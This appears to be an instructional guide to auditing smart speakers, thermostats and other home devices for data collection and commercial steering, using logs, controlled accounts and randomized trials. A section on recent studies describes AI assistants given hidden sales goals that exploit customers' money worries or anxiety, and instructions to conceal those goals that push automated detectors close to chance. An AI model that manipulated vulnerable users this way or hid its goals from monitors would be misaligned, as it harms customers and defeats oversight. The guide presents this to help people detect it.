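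The measurements are six years old, and newer speakers may make accidental recordings more or less often. A household can estimate its own rate by going through a week of the speaker's history and counting the entries that nobody remembers prompting. An accidental recording does not show whether the company used it to choose an advertisement or an answer.

### Tracing an action back to its cause

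Knowing what triggered a device's action is often more useful than knowing only that it acted. Event provenance is the chain of events and commands that led to an action. *SmartEx* (2024) gives the example of a television that could have been muted by an automation rule, a command from other software or someone with a remote control. SmartEx lists every way the television could have been muted and compares each with the events in the log. If the log shows that the television was on during a nearby meeting and that the household had a rule to mute it then, the rule is the likely cause.

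This works only if the system logged the right events. *IoTDots* (2018) finds the places in a smart-home app's code that handle events and commands, and logs what passes through them. An investigator can then look for changes that nobody authorised. Households rarely have access to the code, so they depend on whatever the manufacturer or the home hub logged.

Sometimes the auditor also needs to know where a setting came from. *Program Analysis of Commodity IoT Applications for Security and Privacy* (2018) examined 230 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform and found that most of them set devices using either a value the developer had chosen or one the user had entered. In one of its code examples, an app adjusts the heating when someone arrives home. If the user leaves the temperature blank, the app starts from 68°F when the house is using little electricity and 63°F otherwise, then adds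 five degrees, so the family comes home to 73°F or 68°F. They might think the thermostat is overruling them, but the developer chose those values as defaults for anyone who left the temperature blank.

A correct chain of causes can also start with a false event. In an example from *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021), an attacker fakes a signal from a motion detector, which puts the house into "home" mode and turns on a light. A log would accurately trace the light to the mode and the mode to the motion detector. Only someone who knew that the house was empty would see that something was wrong.

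Captured traffic can confirm an action even when the device keeps no log. *PingPong* (2019) showed that events such as a smart plug switching on produce recognisable patterns of packets, despite encryption. For two plugs and a garden sprinkler, it also found that the patterns between the device and its server were similar whether the command came from a phone in the home, a phone elsewhere or an automation service. So the pattern can show that the plug switched on at 2 a.m., but not whether the command came from a former partner's phone or a forgotten automation rule. To find that out, the auditor needs the account's command history.

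### A short log, line by line

Suppose the coffee family's router was already recording connections, and the auditor combines that record with the speaker's history, the home hub's log and the family's shopping account. The combined log, invented for this example, covers the dinner, the next morning's question and the purchase.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 19:42:06 | Router | Speaker sends 38 kB to the assistant's server in 5 seconds |
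| Thu 19:42:07 | Speaker history | "worth fixing or"; no reply |
| Thu 21:15:30 | Speaker history | "coffee machines under a hundred pounds"; daughter's voice |
| Fri 07:30:00 | Home hub | Coffee machine plug on; rule "Weekday breakfast" |
| Fri 07:58:11 | Speaker history | "how do I descale a coffee machine"; reply names the brand |
| Sat 11:20:44 | Shopping account | Machine of that brand ordered; father's phone |

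At 19:42:06, during dinner, the speaker sent about as much data as a few seconds of speech would produce, and the history entry a second later confirms that it was speech. Nobody had asked the speaker anything, so this looks like an accidental activation. The two clocks may differ slightly, so the auditor should check them with a test command before treating the entries as one event.

The transcript doesn't contain the brand, but it may be incomplete, so the auditor should play the recording if the account saved it. If the brand isn't in the recording either, and the router shows no other upload that evening, the smart speaker probably didn't send the part of the conversation the family is worried about.

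At 21:15 the daughter asked about coffee machines, and her parents may not have known she did. Her question gave the assistant an ordinary way to detect that someone in the house was interested in buying one. The voice label could be wrong, so someone should ask her whether the question was hers. A rule turned on the plug at 07:30, and that was unrelated to the complaint.

The entry at 07:58 confirms the family's report that the speaker named the brand, but it doesn't show why. The brand may have come from the daughter's question, a paid placement or the descaling manual. Telling these apart requires a test with controlled accounts (fresh accounts with scripted histories).

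Saturday's order shows that someone using the father's phone bought the machine. The log would look the same if the family had already settled on that brand over dinner. Telemetry like this can show what a device collected and did, but not whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

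## Testing the device with controlled accounts

The coffee family's records left three possible reasons why the speaker named the brand: the daughter's question the evening before, a paid placement, or the descaling manual. To test whether her question mattered, an auditor can set up several new speakers, ask some of them her question, and then ask all of them how to descale a coffee machine. If both groups name the brand about equally often, her question probably wasn't the reason. This is a black-box experiment, in which the auditor controls the system's inputs and compares its outputs without seeing how it works inside.

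### Designing the experiment

Each speaker needs a fresh account, because the family's own account contains years of purchases and requests that could affect the answer. The auditor resets every speaker to factory settings, registers it with a new email address, and enters the same age, location and preferences on each account. The speakers also have to be in separate rooms, or the control speakers will pick up the treatment.

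The treatment is whatever the auditor suspects caused the difference. The coffee family would suspect both the daughter's question and the dinner conversation, so the experiment needs three groups of smart speakers. The auditor plays the control group a recorded dinner conversation about holidays. The question group gets the same recording, and then someone asks each speaker about coffee machines under a hundred pounds. The dinner group gets a conversation of the same length that mentions the brand but doesn't include the wake word. The next morning, the auditor asks every speaker the descaling question.

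| Speakers that name the brand more often | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Question group only | The assistant used the earlier question |
| Dinner group only | The dinner conversation reached the assistant and affected its answer |
| No group | Everyone gets the same answer, perhaps from the manual or from an advertisement shown to all customers |

If no group differs, the experiment can't tell the manual from an advertisement that every customer hears. That would take evidence from the company.

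The auditor should decide in advance how long to wait and what to count. One night is enough if the assistant uses recent requests directly, but a company may take weeks to update an advertising profile. An auditor who checks daily and stops when an interesting result appears will find more steering than there is. What is counted should be specific, such as whether the speaker's first answer contains the brand name, and the person scoring the answers shouldn't know which group of accounts each answer came from.

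One speaker per group is not enough, because assistants often give different answers to the same question. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, dealt with this by creating two accounts for each setting with the same name, age and behaviour. Any difference between the two must come from something other than the treatment, so an auditor should ignore differences of that size between groups. The researchers also ran more than a dozen devices at the same time, between March and April 2026, so that a new marketing campaign would affect all of them.

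Finally, the auditor has to allow for the number of comparisons. If a company uses 100 advertising labels and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% threshold, about five will seem to differ between the groups even if the treatment did nothing.

### Labels that were there before the conversation

The largest study of this kind on voice assistants shows why the control group matters. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reports 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries on Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, run in 2023 and 2024. The researchers tested whether the companies use people's questions to sort them into advertising categories. They reset the devices, created new accounts, and gave each account a persona, a set of questions that a certain kind of person might ask. They used ten accounts per persona and waited before checking each account's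 categories.

They also checked 200 Google accounts that nobody had used. Google had already labelled 195 of them, with labels such as "Homeowners".

Suppose someone asks a Google speaker about fixing a leaking roof and then finds "Homeowners" in their advertising profile. The label may not have come from the question. If 97.5% of unused accounts carry it, an experiment with ten accounts that all ask about roofs would find it on all ten about 78% of the time, even if the questions had no effect. The label may also be true of the person, which makes it easier to believe that Google inferred it from the question.

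The study found that the assistants' labels could be wrong or inconsistent, and that changes could take days or weeks to appear. So an empty profile the morning after a conversation isn't evidence that the company ignored what was said.

A worked example shows how the comparison goes. An auditor asks ten speakers about coffee machines, and two weeks later finds the label "Kitchen appliances" on 8 of the 10 accounts. On its own this looks like strong evidence. But 7 of the 10 control accounts, which never mentioned coffee, have it too. The estimated effect of the questions is therefore

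8/10 − 7/10 = 1/10,

or ten percentage points, not eighty.

Even those ten points may be due to chance. Of the 20 accounts, 15 have the label. If the questions had no effect and the labels fell at random, the treated group would get eight or more of them exactly half the time. If 8 treated accounts and only 3 controls had the label, the probability would be 3.5%, which would be reasonable evidence of an effect.

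The result doesn't show that the questions had no effect, either. If they raised the share of labelled accounts from 70% to 80%, the auditor would need nearly 300 accounts in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. A household can't run that many accounts, so it should report the result as inconclusive.

An easier improvement is to record the labels before the treatment begins. If seven of the eight treated accounts already had "Kitchen appliances" on the first day, the questions could have added that label to at most one account. The control group is still necessary, because companies also add labels to accounts with no activity.

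### Advertisers' bids for Echo users

A company's own labels show only what it chooses to disclose. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2023) instead looked for evidence in the automated auctions where advertisers bid to show an advertisement to a particular website visitor. Advertisers tend to bid more when they know something about the visitor. If a person's use of a speaker raises the bids to reach them on websites, information about that use has probably reached the advertising system.

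The researchers set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and internet address, and assigned each an interest such as fashion, pets or dating. They installed the 50 most-reviewed skills (Alexa's name for apps) in that category on each speaker and used a synthetic voice to speak the sample commands. A tenth speaker, the control, had no skills installed. They then visited websites while logged in to each account, at the same time and from the same area, and compared bids only for advertising slots that had loaded on all ten accounts.

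After installation alone, six rounds of visits showed no clear difference between the accounts. After the synthetic voice had used the skills, the researchers made 25 more rounds, and the median bids for the nine interest accounts were roughly two to five times the control's. They tested each difference and applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which allows for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, here nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. Six of the nine accounts had adjusted values below the 0.05 threshold. The fashion account had the sixth smallest p-value, 0.010, so its adjusted value was 0.010 × 4 = 0.040.

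The study's best-known figure, that some bids were 30 times higher, compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average. That account was also one of the three whose bids did not differ significantly from the control's overall, so the figure should be interpreted with caution. A few advertisers may have known a lot about the account, or a few bids may just have been unusually high.

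When the researchers requested the accounts' data, Amazon returned advertising interests for only three of them: fashion, smart home, and health and fitness. Of these, only fashion also had significantly higher bids, so an auditor who checked only Amazon's interest labels would have missed five of the six accounts with higher bids. Amazon labelled the health and fitness account with electronics and do-it-yourself tools, and later stopped returning an interest file for it.

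The advertisements themselves were harder to interpret. The connected-car account, which had skills from car makers, received advertisements from Ford and Jeep, but the other accounts did too. These advertisements are therefore not evidence of targeting. Amazon's dehumidifier advertisement appeared only on the health and fitness account, seven times, and may have been related to that account's air-quality skill. But it may also have been a coincidence, since Amazon's Wi-Fi router advertisement appeared only on the religion account, 12 times, for no apparent reason.

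The design's main weakness is that it used only one speaker and one account per interest. Repeating the website visits 25 times reduces the noise in the bids, but anything unusual about the control account would affect all nine comparisons. This is less of a worry because there was no difference before anyone used the skills. Together, the bids and the interest files are good evidence that Amazon used people's interactions with Alexa for advertising. Amazon hadn't clearly disclosed this in its policies at the time, and it updated them after the researchers released an early version of their results.

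The experiment tested the records created by installing and using skills, such as a record of someone opening a dating app. It provides very little evidence about what a company might learn from the sound of a voice. The synthetic voice addressed every command to the speaker, and nobody held a conversation nearby to see whether it would affect the bids, so the study neither confirms nor rules out the coffee family's suspicion about dinner. The researchers reported that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings for targeted advertising at the time, though it had patented the idea. They studied advertisements on websites, not on the Echo itself.

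Both studies tested assistants that predate the current conversational versions, and the Echo experiment drew its websites from a list dated September 2021. The 2026 audits of TikTok and other social media have improved the method, but their results don't apply to smart speakers.

### Assistants that push only some customers

An auditor can compare labels and bids by counting, but conversation is harder to test because an assistant may promote a product only when a user says a certain thing. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) warns that hidden aims in language models may appear only with particular phrasings or kinds of user, or only occasionally. It tested automated detectors on single replies in which the aim was plainly expressed. Methods that looked strong under controlled conditions failed in an open setting, and neither larger models nor models trained to reason eliminated the difference in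 performance.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examined one such aim, a sales goal. A company that puts an AI model on its website can set this goal in the system prompt, a set of instructions that customers never see. The paper studied what happens when a customer then mentions a weakness. In one example, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the system prompt included an instruction to promote the voucher, the model recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

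The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions like this one, each with two options, and put them to 15 models. They first recorded which option each model clearly preferred, then made the other option the company's goal, so any increase in recommendations of that option would come from the instruction rather than the model's own preference. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by a sentence. For example, one said that money was extremely tight and the other that money was not an issue. Other pairs dealt with anxiety, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask. Combining these with five kinds of system prompt produced 619,600 replies, which two AI models labelled. When two human annotators agreed on a reply, the AI labels matched theirs 96% of the time.

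To measure whether a model targets the weakness, the researchers compared how often it used the customer's situation to push the goal. If *e* is that rate, the targeting effect is

(*e* with goal, weak − *e* without goal, weak) − (*e* with goal, control − *e* without goal, control).

The subtraction removes pressure that the assistant would apply to any customer. For the nine open-source models with an openly stated goal, the effect was 10.4 percentage points for lack of money and 6.7 for anxiety. The effect was negative for lack of knowledge, so those models used that weakness less than its opposite. Of the 15 models, 12 used anxiety or money worries to support the company's goal, and all but GPT-6.1-sol followed the goal. GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies.

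Jiang and colleagues then asked whether an auditor could detect this from the conversation alone, and divided the problem into three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the reply push an option by exploiting what the customer disclosed?
- If a reply pushes an option, does it exploit the disclosure or argue from the option's merits?
- If a reply pushes an option, did the company give the assistant that goal?

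On the question about exploitation versus merits, the best detector that saw only the reply was right 79% of the time, and 83% when it also saw the customer's message. Guessing would give 50%. These detectors were fairly small language models trained on labelled examples. General-purpose models given only a description of the task averaged at most 62%.

Those percentages come from test sets in which half the replies were exploitative. In practice the share is likely to be much smaller. Suppose that 10 in 100 sales pushes exploit a disclosure, and that the detector is right 83% of the time both on those and on the other 90. It would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 15, so roughly two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. An auditor could use the detector to choose which conversations to read, but not as grounds for accusing a company.

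The detectors failed most clearly at judging whether a push came from a company goal. The score is how often a detector rated a push that came from such a goal above one that didn't, so 50% again means guessing. With an openly stated goal, the score was 94.9% on models of the kind used in training. When the system prompt told the assistant to hide its goal and sound neutral, the score fell to 61.2%, and to 53.3% on models the detector had never seen. The two human annotators did little better, getting 56% and 66% of a sample of 50 such replies right.

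Training on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the 53.3% to 84.3%. But this gain depends on the auditor anticipating how companies will hide their goals. Detectors also lost 11 points when the customer disclosed a kind of weakness not in the training examples. They missed more exploitation in replies to customers with a real weakness than in replies to the controls. The researchers suggest that comforting and manipulative sentences share most of their words when both mention the customer's trouble.

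Even when a detector correctly identifies a push, it may not come from the company. With no goal in the system prompt, the open-source models still steered customers towards the option they normally didn't prefer in 13.9% of replies.

The study used single written exchanges in English, with invented companies and two options each time. The goal always went against the model's own preference, so the study did not test cases where a company pays to promote something the assistant would have recommended anyway. A home assistant remembers past conversations and speaks aloud, so these detection rates may not apply to it.

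The paired sentences are still useful at home. An auditor could use twenty new accounts to ask a speaker to compare two broadband packages, mentioning being short of money on ten and saying money isn't a problem on the other ten. The auditor can't remove the company's instructions, though, so they can't see how the assistant would answer without a goal. A difference between the groups could just be good advice, since someone with little money usually should hear about the cheaper package. The difference becomes suspicious when the assistant recommends the more expensive package more often to people who say they're short of money, and gives that as the reason.

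### Inspecting the interface with a checklist

Some steering can be found without an experiment because it is visible on the screen. *Understanding Dark Patterns in Home IoT Devices*, the audit of 57 household devices, gives a procedure that one person can follow. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the researchers reset each device, created a fresh account where needed, and put the device on a network with only the phone that controlled it. They set it up, went through its features and settings, and then tried to leave by logging out, removing the device, and deleting the account. Whenever the interface had a preselected or more prominent option, they chose it. They recorded about 20 hours of video, covering the whole process, and marked each dark pattern against a codebook.

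A household can use a shortened version of that codebook:

| Stage | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Setup | An account is compulsory; a consent box is already ticked; the device asks for a permission without explaining why |
| Everyday use | Advertisements look like ordinary content; the device makes unprompted suggestions or keeps promoting its maker's services |
| Shopping | Optional extras are preselected; the final price differs from the first; wording shames people who decline |
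| Settings | Data sharing is on by default; a control is in another app; the choices are "yes" and "later", with no "never" |
| Leaving | There is no way to log out, delete the account or erase data from the device |

Gunawan and colleagues found at least three kinds of dark pattern on every device, and up to 90 instances on one. More than 60% of the devices made at least one request that users couldn't refuse permanently, like the television that asks every evening for permission to track viewing. On about 60%, the researchers found no way to delete the account from the device or its app. Amazon's devices had a median of 58 instances and Google's 33, compared with 15 for the whole sample, but the two companies also made many of the cameras, doorbells and speakers, where dark patterns were most common. Screens contained far more dark patterns than voice interfaces did, partly because the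 study included few speakers and concentrated on visual designs.

Following each path to the end matters. The researchers at first marked Ring's app for offering no way to cancel a subscription, because a message sent users to the company's website. When they later tried to delete the account, the app displayed a notice that this would cancel any subscriptions, so they withdrew the mark.

Two people using the same checklist will often disagree. Two of the researchers independently marked the same recordings, and their agreement on which patterns were present was 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the number of instances was 0.42. Agreement rose to 0.67 when they grouped the patterns into 16 broader types. A report that a fridge nags is therefore more reliable than a report that it nags 14 times, and a second person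 should check the recordings.

Dark patterns are also often hard to tell from badly designed menus. MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, had 26 people inspect the screen software of four car brands in its factory state. The reviewers kept an observation only if the design made it harder to protect one's privacy and easier for the maker to collect data or keep the customer, so they discarded screens that were merely confusing. The same rule suits household devices. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also found that users were less suspicious of subtler dark patterns, so the checklist should cover parts of the interface that nobody has complained about.

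An overall score can hide the details an auditor needs. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026) rated the privacy controls of Google Home, Alexa and Siri at 0.90, 0.84 and 0.91 out of 1. None of its scores measures steering, but they illustrate the problem. All three assistants got the same mark for how easily users can discover the privacy settings, because the mark depended only on whether the main menu had an entry point. Yet an important Siri control, the setting for whether Apple may use recordings to improve Siri, was outside the assistant's own menu.

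Checklists also miss patterns that appear after the check. Gunawan and colleagues studied each device for one short period and regard their counts as lower limits, since some patterns may appear only after repeated use or a software update. Samsung's fridge was among the 57 devices they studied, but they finished three years before an update brought advertisements to some models.

### Changing systems and personalised answers

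A company can replace the model behind an assistant without changing anything on the speaker. If the auditor tests the treated accounts in March and the controls in April, a new model could produce the whole difference between them. Testing both groups at the same time avoids this, but the result still describes only the assistant as it was at the time of the test. The auditor should record the date and software version, and keep the script so that someone can repeat the test after an update.

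Personalisation causes a different problem, since opposite effects on different people can cancel out. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, showed how to look for this. They ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days in November 2024, with an AI model deciding what each account would like or follow. There were 14 personas with 80 accounts each. Within a persona, every account followed the same instructions, but the researchers changed the age, gender or location that some of them showed to X. They then calculated

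Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π],

where *Y* is some measure of what X showed the account, such as the share of political posts, *s*₁ and *s*₀ are two versions of the displayed detail, such as ages 55 and 25, and π is the persona's way of behaving, which stays the same. Most audits compare accounts that differ in both age and behaviour, and so can't tell which of them the system responded to.

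Changing the displayed details had almost no effect on average across all the personas, but it did affect individual personas, in different directions and by different amounts. There were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, which suggests that around half of them were false positives. The study is therefore better evidence that X treats people differently than evidence of how it treats any one of them. Similarly, a home speaker might name its maker's own brand more often to people who ask for the cheapest product and less often to people who ask for the best one, and an auditor who pooled the two groups would find no effect. An auditor who plans to test each kind of customer separately needs more accounts and a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, so this is worth doing only if the complaint gives some reason to expect a difference.

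Test accounts may also get different treatment because they don't look like customers. A new test account has no purchases, and its fifty questions come one after another in a synthetic voice. A company's software might classify it as a bot, or have too little history to personalise anything. Neither is an attempt to deceive the auditor, though a company could also programme a device to recognise a test. Iqbal and colleagues tried to make their browsing look human by waiting 10 to 30 seconds between pages. Morosini and colleagues had an AI model react to each post because scripted accounts behave too predictably.

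The best check is to repeat part of the script on accounts that real people have used for years. These accounts have no identical control, so they can't replace the main experiment. But if the speaker in the family's kitchen names the brand nine times out of ten and never names it on the fresh accounts, the fresh accounts didn't reproduce something about the family's account.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss even when the accounts are realistic. If an assistant pushes a product in a fraction *q* of conversations, the probability of seeing no push in *n* conversations is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If it pushes the product in one conversation in 50, an auditor who runs 50 conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no push, and needs about 150 conversations to bring that chance below 5%. More conversations don't help if the push depends on something the script never mentions, such as the user being short of money.

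## Measuring whether behaviour in the home changed

Controlled accounts can show what the speaker does, but not whether it changed what the family bought. The effect of a device is the difference between what people did with it and what they would have done without it. For one person on one occasion, that is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0),

where *Y*(1) is what the person does after hearing the suggestion, such as 1 for buying the brand and 0 for not buying it, and *Y*(0) is what the same person would have done on that occasion without the suggestion. Nobody can observe both, because the family can't live through the same weekend twice. An auditor can only estimate the average effect over many days or many households.

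### Why before-and-after comparison fails

Comparing the month before a feature arrived with the month after can't show by itself that the feature changed behaviour, because other things may have changed too, such as the weather or the price of a brand at the supermarket. People also tend to start checking after an unusual week, and the weeks that follow are usually more ordinary, whatever the device does.

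Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017) examines a Nest feature that gradually makes a home's temperature schedule more economical. About four weeks after the feature started in summer 2016, the scheduled cooling temperature had risen by about 0.7°F (0.4°C) in homes that had accepted it. It had also risen by about 0.1°F in a randomly chosen control group that had no access to the feature. A researcher who compared only the before and after temperatures in the homes that accepted the feature would have attributed the whole 0.7°F rise to it.

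Comparing users with everyone else can be worse. Between mid-July and the end of October, air conditioners ran for an average of 238 hours in the homes that accepted Seasonal Savings, an energy-saving feature, and 156 hours in the whole group that Nest had selected for a possible offer. Nest offered the feature only to homes that were already running a cooling schedule, so the homes that accepted it were bound to use more air conditioning. Someone who overlooked this could conclude that the feature increased cooling by about half.

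Random assignment deals with both problems. If the days or homes that get the feature are chosen at random, the weather, the discounts and people's habits will affect both groups about equally, and an auditor can calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Random on and off days in one household

A household can run a randomised trial on its own device without help from the company. The trial needs a feature the household can switch off and a choice that comes up often. Buying the coffee machine can't be tested this way, because the family did it only once.

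Suppose the family now keeps four brands of capsule for the new machine, and the speaker recommends the same one every morning. The family writes "on" on 30 cards and "off" on another 30, shuffles them, and turns one over each evening to decide whether the speaker will make its recommendation the next day. Strict alternation would be riskier, since a parent who works every other day might be home only when the feature is on. The family decides beforehand to record whether the first cup of the day comes from the recommended brand, and keeps all four brands in stock. If someone forgets to switch the feature off, the day still counts as an off-day, because people may forget more often on certain kinds of day.

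After 60 days, the invented results are:

| | Recommended brand | Another brand |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on-days | 14 | 16 |
| 30 off-days | 6 | 24 |

The estimated effect is

14/30 − 6/30 = 8/30,

or about 27 percentage points. That would be a large effect if it were real.

To see how easily chance could produce it, suppose the recommendations had no effect. The family would then have chosen the brand on the same 20 days whichever cards came up, and only the shuffle decided how many of the 20 were on-days. The probability that exactly *k* of them were is

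C(30, *k*) × C(30, 20 − *k*) / C(60, 20),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of *n*. Adding up the probabilities for 14 or more gives 2.7%. A result equally lopsided in the other direction, with six or fewer, is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 5.4%. This calculation is known as Fisher's exact test.

The p-value is just above the usual 5% threshold, but it would have been 2.5% if the family had chosen the coffee brand on one fewer off-day, and 9.5% if they had chosen it on one fewer on-day. The results are compatible with anything from almost no effect to one of nearly 50 percentage points, so the recommendations may well matter, but the family has learned very little about how much.

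The family could not practically detect smaller effects. If the recommendations raised the brand's share from 20% to 30% of days, an increase any coffee company would welcome, the family would need nearly 300 days of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which means drawing cards for more than a year and a half. Even a clear result would apply only to this family, this speaker and these capsules.

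### Carry-over and blinding

An on-day can affect the off-day after it, which is called carry-over. Someone who tries the recommended capsule on Monday and likes it may choose it again on Tuesday, when the speaker makes no recommendation. Suppose a recommendation raises the chance of choosing the brand by 30 percentage points the same day and by 10 points the next. In a random order, on-days and off-days are about equally likely to follow an on-day, so the extra 10 points raise both averages by about the same amount and barely change the difference between them. The measured effect would be about 30 points, although leaving the feature on permanently would raise the brand's share by 40.

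A lasting habit is a bigger problem. If the first week of recommendations makes the family loyal to a brand, they will choose it on both on-days and off-days, so the trial will show no effect even though the steering worked.

The family could switch the feature on or off for a week at a time and ignore the first few days of each week, so that short-lived effects have time to fade. But it would then have fewer data points, because it would be comparing weeks instead of days. There are only 70 ways to arrange four on-weeks and four off-weeks, so even a perfect result, with the four highest counts all in on-weeks, would have a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or 2.9%. With three weeks of each, the p-value could not fall below 10%.

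The family also knows which days are which. A father convinced the speaker is manipulating him might avoid the brand out of defiance when the speaker recommends it, or choose it to prove his point. Blinding, or keeping people from knowing which condition they are in, is hard when everyone in the kitchen can hear the speaker. Someone who doesn't drink coffee can draw the cards, and nobody should add up the results before the end. If the settings allow it, the family could also have the speaker recommend a different brand on off-days, so that every morning sounds alike. But the trial would then compare one recommendation with another, and could miss an effect they share, such as making people drink more coffee.

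Some features can't be tested by turning them on some days and off others. According to Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings*, the thermostat changes the schedule by a fraction of a degree a day, for a total of about 2°F, and the new schedule stays in place after the adjustments end unless someone changes it. Anyone who leaves the programme can't rejoin until the next season it is offered, so a household can switch it off only once per season. An icon appears while the feature is running, so the household can also see which condition it is in.

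### Holdouts run by the company

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by withholding a feature from a random group of homes, called a holdout. The effect is the average outcome in homes with the feature minus the average in the holdout. The shopping experiments with planted steering made the same kind of comparison, but a company can make it in real homes, over months, with people who don't know that a feature is being withheld. The comparison also works for purchases that each household makes only once.

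Small changes are easier to detect across many homes. With 100,000 homes in each group, a rise from 20% to 21% in the share that buy a brand would be more than five times its standard error, so chance would be a very poor explanation. A single household, such as the coffee family, could not detect a change that small in a lifetime.

The company should assign whole households, because a home with the feature on its kitchen speaker but not on its bedroom speaker belongs in neither group. It also has to measure more than use of the feature. Suppose a television maker finds that homes with a new row of recommendations click on that row more than homes without it. This result is certain, because homes without the row can't click on it. It doesn't show that the row changed what people watched, since viewers may be using it to reach programmes they would otherwise have searched for by name. The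 company would need to compare everything the two groups watched, including programmes they found some other way.

Outsiders can seldom run a holdout, so they have to trust the company's account of one. An auditor who gets access should ask for the date the company chose its main outcome, the results for every outcome it recorded, and the number of homes that dropped out of each group.

### Randomised encouragement

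An auditor often can't assign people to use a feature, because they have to agree to it. In a randomised encouragement, randomly chosen people get an offer to use the feature, which they can refuse. The auditor then compares everyone who got the offer, including those who refused, with everyone who didn't. Comparing only those who accepted would bring back the problem of the heavy air-conditioning users.

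This comparison gives the effect of the offer. To get the effect of using the feature, the auditor divides it by the difference in uptake:

(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) / (*D*₁ − *D*₀).

*Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the average outcomes with and without the offer, and *D*₁ and *D*₀ are the shares of people who use the feature in each group. In an example from Energy Trust of Oregon, the offer reduces energy use by 3% and half of the people selected for the offer take up the feature, so the saving per user is 3% ÷ 50% = 6%.

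The division works because the offer affects only people who use the feature because of it. Call their share of the population *c*. Everyone else would either never use the feature or use it anyway, so they behave the same with or without the offer. The difference in uptake between the groups is therefore *c*, and the difference in outcomes is *c* times the average effect of the feature on the people the offer persuaded. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in uptake gives that average effect.

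The reasoning depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decided who got the offer.
- The offer raised uptake.
- The offer changed behaviour only by getting people to use the feature. This fails if an email about saving energy leads people to turn the heating down by hand, even though they refuse the feature.
- Nobody who would otherwise have used the feature refused it because of the offer.
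- One household's offer did not affect another household's behaviour.

The answer also applies only to people who agreed because of the offer. People who would agree only under pressure, or not at all, might respond quite differently.

Dividing the effect of an offer by a small difference in uptake can produce absurd results. Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, randomly offered smart thermostats to borrowers and then compared their credit scores. In Phoenix, borrowers with the offer gained 7.55 points relative to those without it. Dividing by the difference in uptake turned this into an implausible 154 points per thermostat user, with a standard error of 80. The two estimates imply that uptake differed by only about 5 percentage points, so the division multiplied the gain, and any error in it, by about 20. Across all areas, the offer had no significant effect.

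### The Oregon thermostat trial

Thermostats are the best-measured case of home devices affecting behaviour, because they record temperatures around the clock and the results show up on energy bills. The Oregon evaluation is also a good example of outsiders checking a company's own experiment. Nest ran the trial and analysed the results, then gave its data and code to independent evaluators.

For winter 2016/2017, Nest randomly selected 9,144 thermostats for a possible offer and kept 6,024 as controls. Some didn't qualify and some owners refused, so 73.4% of the selected thermostats ended up with the feature. Heating ran 7.5 minutes a day less in the selected group than in the control group. The effect per user was therefore 7.5 ÷ 0.734, or about 10 minutes a day, which was 4.75% of heating time. Gas bills from a small part of the sample showed somewhat higher savings, but the margins of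 error were wide enough to include the main result.

In summer the feature reduced cooling time by only 0.81%, or about an hour and a half over the season. Nest calculated a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true effect could have been zero. Nest had reported a saving of 2.4%, the average of an estimate based on running time and another based on the change in temperature settings. The evaluators kept only the running-time estimate. Raising a setting does little if the air conditioner would have been off anyway, which is common in Oregon's mild summers.

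The summer result, about 4 kilowatt-hours per user, would have been too small to detect in the electricity bills of 600 homes. The evaluators calculated that such an analysis would have had a margin of error of 200 kilowatt-hours. After a later thermostat pilot, evaluators for Energy Trust of Oregon recommended studying more than 1,000 heat pumps and 2,000 air conditioners to get precise enough results. A single household could not detect an effect this small by comparing this July's bill with last July's.

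### How many people noticed

Among Seasonal Savings users, 58% of those surveyed after the summer and 55% of those surveyed after the winter said they had noticed temperature changes in their homes, although the program is based on the idea that people won't perceive small adjustments. About a third felt less comfortable, and more than half had overridden at least some of the new settings.

These figures cover only users who remembered switching the feature on, 121 in summer and 194 in winter. More than a fifth of the surveyed users did not remember doing so, perhaps because someone else in the house had accepted the offer. Only 7% of users who received the summer survey completed it, and only 4.8% completed the winter one. People with a cold bedroom may have been more likely to answer.

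The evaluators asked the control group about comfort and satisfaction with the thermostat in general, but not whether it had noticed any changes. So we can't know how many people without the feature would also have reported changes. They might well have done so, since the temperature in any house goes up and down. If 40% of the control group had said yes, the feature would explain only 15 to 18 percentage points of the reports. Asking the control group about changes would have provided a false-alarm rate, which the experiments with planted steering also lack.

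The order of the summer questions may have raised the figure too. The question about whether people had noticed anything came just after a statement that their thermostat had automatically made small adjustments. About a third of the people who had noticed nothing still reported changing the temperature themselves. They may have been reacting to the feature without realising it, or doing what they did every year.

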